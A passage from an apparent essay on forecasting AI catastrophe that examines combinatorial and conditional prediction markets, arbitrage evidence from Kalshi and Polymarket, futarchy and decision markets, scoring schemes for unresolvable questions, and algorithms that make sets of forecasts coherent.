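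The market maker also has to know whether each trader can cover the worst possible loss, which again depends on every combination. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) addresses both problems. The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded further work, including *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2014). Until 2015, George Mason University ran two public markets of this kind, first DAGGRE on world politics and then SciCast on science and technology. They showed that ordinary users can trade on linked questions while software keeps the prices coherent. They provide little evidence about rare catastrophes because their questions covered other topics.

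Rana and colleagues propose a newer compromise. Their market maker stores one number for each event and one for each pair, so 11 events need 66 numbers instead of 2,047. It uses trades to estimate which events tend to occur together. However, it cannot represent a link that appears only when three or more events combine. If automated research were dangerous only when regulation was weak and security was poor, the model would capture that imperfectly. For large markets, it must also approximate prices, which can reintroduce small inconsistencies.

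### Prices of 3% and 1%

Most exchanges have no combinatorial market maker, so a reader has to estimate the probability of U given B by dividing the price of "U and B" by the price of B. This works badly when B is rare. Suppose that B trades at 3% and "U and B" at 1%, both rounded to whole percentages. The ratio is 33%, but the unrounded prices could be anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5% for B and from 0.5% to 1.5% for "U and B". The conditional forecast could therefore be anywhere from 14% (0.5 / 3.5) to 60% (1.5 / 2.5). If B traded at 30% and "U and B" at 10%, the same rounding would leave a range of only 31% to 36%.

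Smaller price increments narrow the range, but the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell is often a bigger problem. Rana and colleagues found that in Kalshi markets with between 1,000 and 2,000 contracts outstanding, this gap averaged 5 cents for single events and 12 cents for combinations. A 5-cent gap centered on 3 cents runs from 0.5 to 5.5 cents, so a conditional probability calculated by dividing by that price would be very imprecise.

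A called-off bet avoids this problem because its price is the conditional probability, so rounding to the nearest percent changes it by at most half a percentage point. But if the condition has a 3% chance of being met, traders get a refund 97% of the time, so they have little reason to trade.

A markup on a combined contract raises the ratio by the same proportion. Kalshi sells such contracts as parlays, which pay only if several events, called legs, all happen. Rana and colleagues requested quotes for 33 two-leg parlays that paired a basketball result with a tennis result. All 33 cost more than the product of the two separate prices, and 13 cost more than the cheaper leg alone, which no probability distribution allows. Traders could not necessarily make a risk-free profit from those 13, because the quotes were prices to buy at, and selling prices for two-leg parlays averaged at least 24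 cents lower.

The prices of parlays that people bought look more reasonable. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 12,639 Kalshi parlay trades from late April to mid-May 2026 whose legs came from different games. The median price was within 1% of the product of the leg prices for two, three and four legs. It was 7% above that product for eight legs, 22% for ten and 31% for eleven, although few trades had that many. A contract on a whole chain of steps towards catastrophe would be a parlay with many legs, and if its price were 31% too high, any conditional forecast calculated from it would be too.

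In the same study, parlays that cost 30 cents won only about 24% of the time, even though the prices of their individual legs were well calibrated. This is hard to reconcile with the accurate prices of short parlays. The 15 days covered a limited number of games, and many parlays must have shared legs, so a few surprising results could have made many of them lose.

### How well arbitrage works on real exchanges

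Arbitrage means combining trades at incoherent prices to make a profit whatever happens. Polymarket provides an unusually clean test of arbitrage because traders can correct one kind of incoherence much more easily than another. Suppose that exactly one of three candidates must win. Together, a No token on the first candidate and a No token on the second always pay the same as $1 plus a Yes token on the third. They pay $1 if either of the first two wins and $2 if the third wins. Polymarket has a converter that immediately turns No tokens into the equivalent cash and Yes tokens, but it has none for the opposite direction. A trader who finds all three Yes tokens on sale for a total of 97 cents therefore has to buy them and wait for the result to collect $1.

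Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes reconstructed the order books for sampled hours in April and May 2026. They found 36 episodes of mispricing that the converter could exploit and 2,098 in the opposite direction. For events listed up to the end of 2025, they estimated that traders made about $1.09 million with the converter and only $32,000 by assembling complete sets and waiting. The pattern fits the idea that traders avoid tying up their money, though the two directions could differ for other reasons.

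Mispricing can also last when traders cannot quickly profit from it. In an analysis of 624 episodes, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, effectively the whole hour of observation. Of the other 258, those in the direction without a converter lasted a median of 16 seconds.

Waiting is a much greater problem for questions about 2100. Buying a complete set for 97 cents returns 3.1% if it pays out in a year, but only about 0.04% a year if it pays out at the end of the century. At an interest rate of 4%, a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth less than 6 cents today. Unless the exchange pays interest on deposits, prices for a partition could add up to far less than 100% without attracting traders to buy the complete set.

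An earlier paper, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025), put arbitrage profits on Polymarket far higher, at about $40 million between April 2024 and April 2025. About $29 million of that came from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. Its method counts purchases up to about an hour apart as one trade and doesn't require traders to buy the unlikely outcomes, so the total probably includes a good deal of ordinary betting. Gebele and colleagues count only visible conversions and complete sets bought within ten minutes, which leaves out slower traders, and find only $291,000 for the same period.

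Neither of those totals is much evidence about links between separate questions. Saguillo and colleagues looked for such links too, using a language model to search more than 46,000 pairs of markets tied to the 2024 US election. After checks by software and by hand, they found 13 pairs with a logical link strict enough for arbitrage. Traders had earned about $95,000 from those pairs, a tiny share of the total.

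Many of the rejected pairs had a looser link, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency, and a condition and a catastrophe are usually related in this way too. Prices of 60% for B and 8% for U are coherent however strongly the two events are connected, so traders have no arbitrage opportunity. They can enforce coherence between them only if there is also a contract that involves both events, such as a called-off bet or one on "U and B".

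When one event implies another and trading is heavy, prices rarely stay incoherent for long. A basketball team that wins by more than a set margin has also won the game, just as near extinction is also a 10% catastrophe. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, followed 173 games and found 290 episodes in which prices broke this rule by enough for a trader to profit. Nearly all occurred during play, where they took up 0.18% of the time and lasted a median of 16 seconds. The typical return was about 1%, and in three quarters of the episodes a trader could buy only about 15 shares. Errors this small don't matter to a forecaster, but long-range questions about AI attract far less trading, as the two-person Manifold market shows.

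Comparing prices from different exchanges adds another error. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared more than 100,000 events across ten platforms, using data up to August 2025. About 6% had an equivalent or logically linked market on another platform. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices typically differed by 2 to 4 cents on the dollar after trading costs. A trader cannot cancel a position on one platform with the opposite position on another, so both must stay open until the questions resolve.

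Small differences in wording contribute to the gaps. During the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket resolved its main market when news networks declared a winner, while Kalshi resolved its market at the inauguration. Before election night, their prices differed by about 3 cents on average and at times by 7 cents. A gap of that size is tolerable for an event near 50%, but it could produce almost any conditional forecast if the condition is priced at 3 cents on one exchange and the joint event at 1 cent on another.

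### Why a pause could look dangerous

Even if none of these problems existed and the market gave an exact value for P(U | B), that value would be the probability of U across all futures in which B happens, including any in which B happens because the risk is already high.

Let B now be an international pause on building more powerful AI systems. In this invented example, alarming incidents have a 20% chance of occurring and would be a sign that AI is hard to control. A pause halves the risk of catastrophe whether or not the incidents occur.

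| | Alarming incidents (20%) | No alarming incidents (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 10% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 20% | 2% |

A pause happens in 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 16%, of futures. In three quarters of those, alarming incidents came first. The two conditional prices should therefore be

P(U | pause) = (0.12 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.01) / 0.16 = 7.8%

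P(U | no pause) = (0.08 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.02) / 0.84 = 3.7%

If governments paused in every future, the risk would be 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01, or 2.8%, compared with 5.6% if they never paused, so a pause halves the risk. Both market prices are correct, but anyone who read them as effects when deciding whether to pause would wrongly conclude that a pause doubles the risk. DeepSeek V4-Pro made the same mistake with the battery tests.

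The market's numbers are the right ones for estimating the overall risk. The law of total probability combines forecasts for the futures in which a pause does and does not occur, and 0.16 × 7.8% + 0.84 × 3.7% gives the correct 4.4%. Using 2.8% and 5.6% instead would give 5.2%. A question writer therefore has to decide whether the answer will be used to estimate a probability or to choose a policy.

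Adding the incidents to the condition would fix the policy reading here. A market on U given incidents and a pause would show 10%, compared with 20% given incidents and no pause. This works only if the question writer knows what else makes a pause more likely. Each extra condition also makes the combined condition less likely to be met.

### Can a market choose the policy?

Hanson has proposed a system he calls futarchy, in which a government adopts a policy if conditional markets predict better results with it than without it, by some agreed measure. This might seem to solve the problem with the pause, because governments would no longer act on hidden reasons of their own.

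The blogger Dynomight argued in 2025 that it doesn't, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads, and whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped. The market refunds bets on the other coin. A day before trading closes, everyone learns which way coin B lands.

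Coin A is the better choice before the announcement, but traders should pay more for coin B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price will fall, the organisers won't flip it, and traders will get their money back. Traders who buy B at any price below $1 therefore make money or break even. When someone ran the experiment, traders did bid B's price far above A's, although the prices were correct by the close.

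In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the early prices are badly biased. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone uses that information to decide. He proposes allowing people with inside knowledge of the decision to trade, and announcing the decision's timing just before it is made, so that traders need not worry about information arriving between their trades and the decision.

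Dynomight's second version of the game has no safe final moment, because each day there is a small chance that the game ends and an equal chance that the truth about coin B comes out. If the game ends first, a contract on B is worth 59 cents. If the truth comes out first, the contract can only win or be refunded. The fair price is therefore 0.59 / 0.795, or 74 cents. The organisers would then flip B, the slightly worse coin, whenever the game ended before the truth was out. Hanson agrees that this price is also misleading. He would hold a fresh market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

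That answer could work for a government that decides on a known date, but not for the conditional questions that people ask about AI catastrophe. If a market opened today on the risk of catastrophe given a pause by 2035, years of new information would arrive between today's price and the decision, and the governments involved might hold secret evidence, so Hanson's condition for bias is met almost by definition.

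By 2026 other critics were arguing that decision markets differ in kind from prediction markets, because their prices help to cause what they are supposed to forecast. On this view, prices can mislead even when officials have no inside knowledge, because traders' beliefs about each other are enough to distort them. Suppose a market decides whether to fund an emergency programme to contain dangerous AI. Traders may expect approval only if other traders have learned something frightening. The predicted risk is then higher with approval than without it, so the market rejects a useful programme. Anyone who traded only on what the programme would achieve would lose money, so the belief can sustain itself.

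The strength of this objection depends on how much of the traders' information is still private at the time of the decision. If the final price already reflects everything they know, approval reveals nothing more and the bias disappears. The bias remains when much of their information is still private, which is also when a market would be most useful. The coin experiment doesn't settle this, because its designer built it to produce the bias and then revealed the secret to everyone.

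### What random decisions would cost

Decision markets have another weakness. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed that in some of these markets, a trader who knows the truth and doesn't care what the government does can still profit by causing a worse choice.

Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two policies has the lower predicted risk of catastrophe. The market correctly puts the risk at 10% under the strict policy. It puts the risk at 30% under the lenient policy, but one trader knows that the true figure is 15%. If the trader moves the lenient price to 15%, the government picks the strict policy, the market cancels all bets on the lenient one, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader moves it to 9%, the government picks the lenient policy, and the true risk is five percentage points higher than it would have been under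 the strict one. Under the logarithmic market maker with b at $100, the trader then expects to gain $4.24, because 9% is still closer to the true figure than 30%.

Making the decision partly at random can remove the incentive to misreport. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a 2014 proof by Chen and colleagues that honest reporting pays again if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides each score by that chance. Suppose the government normally follows the market but gives the policy with the higher predicted risk a 0.5% chance of being chosen. If the government picks that policy, the market multiplies the trader's gain or loss by 200. The trader now expects to gain $6.11 from honestly reporting 15%, while the expected gain from falsely reporting 9% is still $4.24.

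The stakes become impractically large, though. To earn that expected $6.11, the trader must accept a 0.5% chance that the government picks the lenient policy, in which case the trader gains about $3,900 if there is no catastrophe and loses about $13,900 if there is one. The trader must be able to cover that loss the whole time. A higher chance of a random choice would make the stakes smaller, but the government would then more often adopt the policy that looks worse.

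Hanson mentions a simpler version in which prices are conditional on the decision being random, and the market refunds all other bets. The prices then measure effects, because a random decision isn't made for reasons hidden from traders. But if only 1% of decisions are random, traders tie up money in bets that are refunded 99% of the time. Critics add that manipulation becomes cheap. Suppose that officials follow the higher price in 80% of the remaining decisions. A company that bids up its favourite policy then gets it through the market price 79% of the time, and its bets count only in the 0.5% of cases in which a coin toss picks the same policy. In those cases, it could afford to lose up to 158 times what the decision is worth to it. Honest traders could bet against the company, but they would have to commit similar sums for an equally small chance of a payout. One suggestion is to let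 them stake lottery tickets that pay only if the decision is random, which would free most of their money.

A city could reasonably make 1% of its minor spending decisions at random and learn something from the results. Governments are unlikely to decide at random whether to pause AI worldwide, and a single random decision would show only the outcome of the option chosen.

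## Scoring forecasts that may never be resolved

Scores and payouts reward honest forecasts only if someone eventually checks the answers. For AI catastrophe, a question's condition may never be met, the answer may come decades later when the forecaster no longer cares about the score, or nobody may survive to collect a reward. Several schemes avoid these problems by scoring each forecast against other people's forecasts, but they can reward agreement instead of accuracy.

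### Paying only the survivors

Suppose a forecaster believes an outcome U has probability q. The forecaster expects to receive a score with probability s₁ if U happens and s₀ if it does not. Under any proper scoring rule, the best report is the probability of U among the futures in which the score arrives:

best report = q × s₁ / (q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₀)

If U is extinction, s₁ is zero, so the best report is zero no matter how likely the forecaster thinks extinction is. A milder catastrophe produces a smaller bias. A forecaster who gives it a 10% chance, and is half as likely to collect a reward if it happens as if it doesn't, does best to report 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or 5.3%. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an adviser whose client can pay only if it avoids bankruptcy. The adviser does best by reporting a zero risk of bankruptcy.

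Metaculus users have noticed the problem. One wrote, partly as a joke, that the best strategy on the question about extinction by 2100 was "to assign the lowest possible probability". In a later online discussion, another forecaster replied that "even the slightest concern for accuracy should trump the minuscule expected benefit". To gauge that benefit, a participant roughly estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus exists in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user is alive, and a 15% chance that such a user still cares about the points. Together these give about a 1 in 10,000 chance of benefiting.

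The reply is a good argument against cheating, but it also means that points give forecasters no reason to work hard on the question. The same forecaster conceded that the temptation might have some effect on questions with shorter deadlines. One of these, the question about extinction five years after AGI, is due to resolve in 2036.

### Rare conditions and distant deadlines

A conditional forecast counts only if its condition B happens. Honesty is still the best policy, because multiplying a proper score by a constant doesn't change which report does best. But the penalty for a bad answer shrinks. On an ordinary question, a report that differs from the forecaster's belief by d adds d² to the expected Brier score. On a conditional question it adds only

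P(B) × d²

If B has a 2% chance of happening, a forecaster who believes 30% but reports 10% raises their expected penalty by 0.02 × 0.20², or 0.0008. An error of less than three percentage points on an ordinary question would raise it as much. Few people would spend an afternoon on research to avoid so small a penalty. Multiplying the score by 50 would restore the average penalty, but forecasters would then face a large gain or loss 2% of the time and nothing otherwise.

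Distant deadlines weaken incentives even when the condition is certain. In markets they also bias prices, because betting against an unlikely event ties up more money than betting on it. If a Yes share costs 2 cents, a No share costs 98 cents, so traders have little reason to correct a Yes price that is too high. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites an earlier study of 1,787 markets that put the bias at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

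Maresca simulated the problem with language models as traders. Moving the deadline from four days to two years added a bias of only 0.72 points. Paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi and Polymarket now do, removed about 83% of the deadline's effect on accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders invested from 17% to 62%. These results are encouraging for questions about the next few years, but a bias of 0.72 points would matter for a catastrophe with a 1% chance, and two years is much shorter than the wait until 2100. Interest also doesn't help traders who bet correctly on extinction, since they wouldn't survive to collect their winnings.

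### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong track records into separate teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median. Organisers can pay within days, even for a question about 2100. They can also ask what would happen if a government adopted a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. That wording avoids the problem in the previous section's example of an AI pause, because forecasters no longer have to consider why governments paused.

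If everyone expects the others to research carefully and reach the same answer, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But there can be other equilibria, as an example from the paper shows. Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, only 500 million is an equilibrium. The argument is weaker when pay depends on a team's median, because one careful person in a team of twelve can't move the median if the other eleven say zero.

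In the main experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. The organisers told one group that they would score it against the actual results, another that they would compare it with a panel of superforecasters, and a third that they would not score it. The table gives the median forecaster's error in standard deviations from the unscored group's average, so lower is better.

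| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error across five percentiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against results | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

Both scored groups clearly beat the unscored one. Scoring against results significantly outperformed reciprocal scoring only on the second measure (p = .03). But as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting a panel of better forecasters, whom the organisers did score against the truth. They could reasonably treat the panel's answers as nearly correct. People predicting a team no better informed than their own have less reason to trust that team's answers.

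A second study came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median was 280,000 for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when 317,000 had died by the end of September. Independent teams can therefore agree and still be badly wrong, though forecasters with ordinary incentives might have missed by as much. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

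The choice of reference group matters a great deal for AI risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast for extinction by AI was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A participant who believed the risk was 3%, but expected to be paid for matching the superforecasters, would have done best to report a number close to 0.38%.

Private information creates a similar problem. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams solve it. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a relevant fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, as might be true of a fact known only inside an AI company, the team misses it about 60% of the time, and a forecaster who knows it then scores better by ignoring it.

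### Self-resolving markets

A self-resolving market settles on its own last forecast. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. If the last forecast is r, a person who moved the forecast from p₀ to p receives

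r × ln(p / p₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))

Someone who raises the forecast from 5% to 8% gains 0.008 if the last forecast is also 8%, and loses 0.007 if it has returned to 5%. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because otherwise a person could profit by misleading whoever came next. An early report has little influence on the last one if enough independent information arrives in between.

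Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under strict conditions. Participants must be rational and risk-neutral, share the same prior beliefs, and know all this about one another. Each person's evidence must be independent of everyone else's once the true outcome is fixed, and no one's evidence can be too weak. The weaker the evidence, the more people the market needs between an early forecaster and the last. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but it is less attractive than honesty because they all earn nothing.

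People who forecast AI catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments but don't share a prior. *Carroll Mechanisms* describes a problem that can arise when a market has two groups with different priors. If the last forecaster comes from one group, the market pays everyone in the other group according to beliefs they reject, so honesty is no longer generally their best strategy. A market divided between sceptics and people worried about AI would have this problem.

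The experiments tested simpler versions that paid out at the closing price. In *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij found practically the same average accuracy in self-resolving and ordinary markets. Traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn after each saw some draws, which fits the theory's assumption of independent evidence unusually well. But many participants failed the comprehension check, so they may have treated both markets as ordinary ones. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, which Lehmann also reviews, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

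Another proposal, *Evidence Markets* (2026), would settle a market using evidence that traders submit. Traders could gain by withholding evidence against their positions, so the design is meant to limit how much they can benefit from selective submission.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction uses one person's answer to predict another's. The organiser asks each person for a simple answer, uses it to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen peer will agree, and scores that probability against the peer's actual answer. Honesty is an equilibrium if everyone starts from a common prior that the organiser knows. When Gao and colleagues tried this in 2014, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful.

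The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. It asks for a person's own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Accurate predictions earn extra points. Suppose the question is whether the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 5%. People predict on average that 30% will say yes, but 40% do. A yes then earns ln(0.4 / 0.3), or 0.29, while a no earns ln(0.6 / 0.7), or −0.15.

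Honest answers can score higher because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. This incentive requires that forecasters share a common prior, that the group is large and that everyone else answers honestly. It also requires fixed answer categories, so organisers have to sort probabilities into ranges.

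Most studies of the method tell participants that honesty maximises their reward without explaining why, so they mainly test whether people believe the claim. Making the claim often works. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the choice was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but they had heard the claim. When the donation was real, they gave 44%. In a rare application to long-range forecasting, experts predicted energy prices, and the scores made little sense. For one oil price, predictions of an 11% to 25% rise and of a rise above 50% both scored well, but a prediction in between scored badly.

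Choice-matching, a related method, pairs an unresolvable question with one that resolves soon. The organiser groups people by their answer to the first question, then pays each person partly for their own accuracy on the second and partly for their group's. If people with different views of AI risk also make different forecasts for 2030, a sceptic should expect the other sceptics' forecasts to be more accurate, and so has a reason to answer the first question honestly and be grouped with them. This incentive disappears if both sides make the same near-term forecasts. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides nearly agreed on whether AI would outperform people by 2100, so pairing the risk question with one like that would give participants almost no reason to answer it honestly.

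Lehmann reviews more than 25 such schemes and concludes that there is too little evidence to recommend using them yet. Asking people without rewarding accuracy often works well, so a scheme that participants do not understand has to outperform that.

### Scoring linked answers together

None of these payment rules rewards coherence across questions, and reciprocal scoring can penalise it. If Ada, Ben and Cleo were the other team, a forecaster who correctly predicted their contradictory medians would earn a perfect score by submitting those medians.

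Organisers could instead ask each person for a full joint distribution and score the probability it gave to whatever happened. With the logarithmic score this is simple, because

ln P(U and B) = ln P(B) + ln P(U | B)

If both events happen in the first section's example, the score is ln(0.06), or −2.81, which is the sum of −0.51 for the condition and −2.30 for the conditional forecast. So joint scoring gives the same incentives as separately scoring the condition and the branch that occurs. The gain in coherence comes from the format, in which one person supplies every part and the organiser calculates P(U) instead of asking for it, so P(U) can't contradict the rest. Joint scoring still gives a branch with a 2% chance only 2% of the weight, and no one would be left to score the forecasts after extinction.

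Joint distributions could also improve reciprocal scoring. The organiser could average the other team's joint distributions, calculate a coherent set of conditional probabilities from the average, and score forecasters against each one at full weight. If a forecaster expects the other team's value for U given B to be 30%, reporting 10% would worsen their expected score by 0.04, fifty times the 0.0008 above. This method was not tested in any of the experiments above, and it would still reward forecasters for agreeing with a group that might be wrong.

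A self-resolving market could similarly run on Hanson's market maker, which keeps prices coherent whatever traders do. *Carroll Mechanisms* considers self-resolution as a way to settle bets on whether one claim is relevant to another, a question no outside event can decide.

### What near-term results reveal about long-range skill

Conditions that resolve within a few years make it possible to check forecasters without relying on anyone's opinion. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend asking about groups of early indicators that are each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another. They also recommend pairing every long-run question with a reciprocal question that gives feedback almost immediately.

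When a condition resolves, it tests only the forecast of P(B), not P(U | B). Two people who both gave B a 40% chance receive the same score, even if one puts the chance of catastrophe given B at 0.1% and the other at 30%. Consistent with this, superforecasters and experts in the tournament have been about equally accurate so far, even though their median forecasts of extinction by AI differed by a factor of eight.

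Even when the two sides disagree about a condition B, finding out whether it happens may reveal little about which side is right. If sceptics give B a 20% chance and worried forecasters give it 40%, the odds that the worried side is right double if B happens. An observer who had thought both sides equally likely to be right would now give the worried side a 67% chance. The worried side could also be right about AI progress but wrong about how dangerous it is.

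Near-term questions about rare events resemble catastrophe more closely, but it takes many of them to show which forecasters are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each event a 1% chance, another gives it 3%, and the first is right. On average, about 325 independent questions would have to resolve before the results favoured the first forecaster by 20 to 1.

In 2023, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock tried to learn more from short track records with Full Accuracy Scoring, which scores forecasts on resolved questions against the results and forecasts on unresolved ones against the crowd's forecast. In data from two past tournaments, it identified skilled forecasters better than track records alone did, especially early on. But the crowd-based scores predicted accuracy very well in one tournament and barely at all in the other. All the questions in both tournaments also eventually resolved,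 so the method shows who will do well on next year's questions, but that doesn't establish who is right about 2100.

Karger and colleagues accept that forecasting accuracy may fall to chance over long periods, but argue that better forecasts one to five years ahead would still be valuable. Short-range scores are a good reason to trust someone's probability that AI research will be automated by 2030, but a much weaker reason to trust their probability of catastrophe if that happens.

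## Algorithms that make a set of forecasts coherent

Some forecasts will contradict each other even when the questions are well written and the payments are sensible. Coherentization changes the forecasts as little as possible to make them all consistent with a single probability distribution. A computer can often do this in seconds, and for sets without conditional forecasts, a theorem guarantees that some coherent set gets a better total score than the original. The theorem does not guarantee a better score for any single forecast, however, and people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe mostly care about one forecast.

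### Why some coherent set always scores better

Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance to extinction caused by AI and a 1% chance to AI killing at least 10% of humanity. Any extinction caused by AI would also count as AI killing at least 10% of humanity, so the first probability should not exceed the second. Moving both to 2% removes the contradiction with the smallest possible sum of squared changes. The table shows the total Brier score of each pair of forecasts (lower is better).

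| What happens | Forecasts of 3% and 1% | Forecasts of 2% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Catastrophe without extinction | 0.9810 | 0.9608 |
| Extinction | 1.9210 | 1.9208 |

The repaired pair scores better in every row. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. It also proves that no other set scores at least as well as a coherent set in every case. The theorem holds for any continuous proper scoring rule, including the Brier and logarithmic scores, even if organisers use a different rule for each event. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), later proofs no longer require the total to be a simple sum.

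This can be proved geometrically by plotting the pair of forecasts as a point, with extinction on one axis and catastrophe on the other. The three possible outcomes are the corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them. The Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that occurs. An incoherent pair lies outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. The score improves by at least the squared distance moved, which is 0.0002 here. The same argument works for other proper scoring rules, which correspond to other measures of distance.

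The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast improves. If extinction happens, the penalty on the extinction forecast rises from 0.941 to 0.960, and only the improvement in the catastrophe forecast makes up for it. If the true chance of extinction was 3% and the mistake was in the catastrophe forecast, the repair has made a correct extinction forecast wrong.

Yuan and colleagues make the same point with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and changing it to 45% makes it worse.

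The theorem also doesn't identify the best coherent set. A forecaster who realises that the 1% was a mistake might change it to 5% and keep the 3%. Neither that pair nor the pair of 2% and 2% is better in every case, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the subject.

### Finding the nearest coherent set

Osherson and Vardi's coherent approximation principle applies this kind of repair to a whole panel. It puts everyone's forecasts into one list and looks for the coherent set that minimises

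the sum of (adjusted forecast − original forecast)² over every forecast by every person

People can contradict themselves or skip questions. If everyone's forecasts are coherent and cover every question, the result is the ordinary average. In general, the result is the same as averaging the answers to each question and then adjusting the averages to make them coherent, with more weight on questions that more people answered.

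Repairing each person's forecasts before averaging them can give a different result from averaging first. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) compares this approach with other options. Suppose a second forecaster gives extinction 1% and catastrophe 9%. The two people's averages are 2% and 5%, which are already coherent and need no repair. Repairing the first person's answers before averaging gives 1.5% and 5.5%. Averaging first therefore hides the first person's mistake.

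The main obstacle is computation, as it was for markets that price every combination of events. Even checking whether a set of forecasts is coherent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Osherson and Vardi used simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the result worse. The search took several hours on the forecasts of a 47-person panel.

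In their earlier paper on scalable algorithms, Predd and colleagues replace the single large problem with many small ones:

1. Form small groups of linked events, such as A, B and "A and B".
2. Make the smallest least-squares change that makes the first group coherent on its own.
3. Do the same for the next group, starting from the updated forecasts.
4. Go through all the groups again until the numbers stop changing.

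No pass can worsen the total Brier score, whichever outcomes occur. In tests, the forecasts converged within ten passes, and the panel that had taken hours to process took about ten seconds. Kotawala's preferred method for repairing answers from several language models also projects them onto a coherent set.

This method is faster, but the result may be coherent only within each group. Suppose forecasts give three events a 50% chance each, and no two of the events can happen together. Any two of these forecasts pass the check because they add up to 100%, but all three are incoherent together because they add up to 150%.

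Predd and colleagues tested the method on five sets of forecasts. Students at Rice University had forecast stock prices and economic indicators, basketball fans had forecast events in two games, and Houston homeowners had answered questions about property prices and pollution. Each person judged 10 simple events and 24 combinations such as "A and not B". The table gives average Brier scores.

| | Stocks | Economy | Game 1 | Game 2 | Houston |
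|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47 | 31 | 29 | 36 | 17 |
| Original forecasts | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Each person repaired separately | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Plain average of the panel | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Whole panel repaired together | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's forecasts improved the scores by 9% to 19%, and repairing the whole panel beat plain averaging by 3% to 14%. The theorem guaranteed some improvement in individual scores, so the interesting result is its size. The improvement was this large partly because many of the original forecasts were very poor, and careful forecasters would gain less. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, which is better than both the original and the individually repaired forecasts about stocks and Houston.

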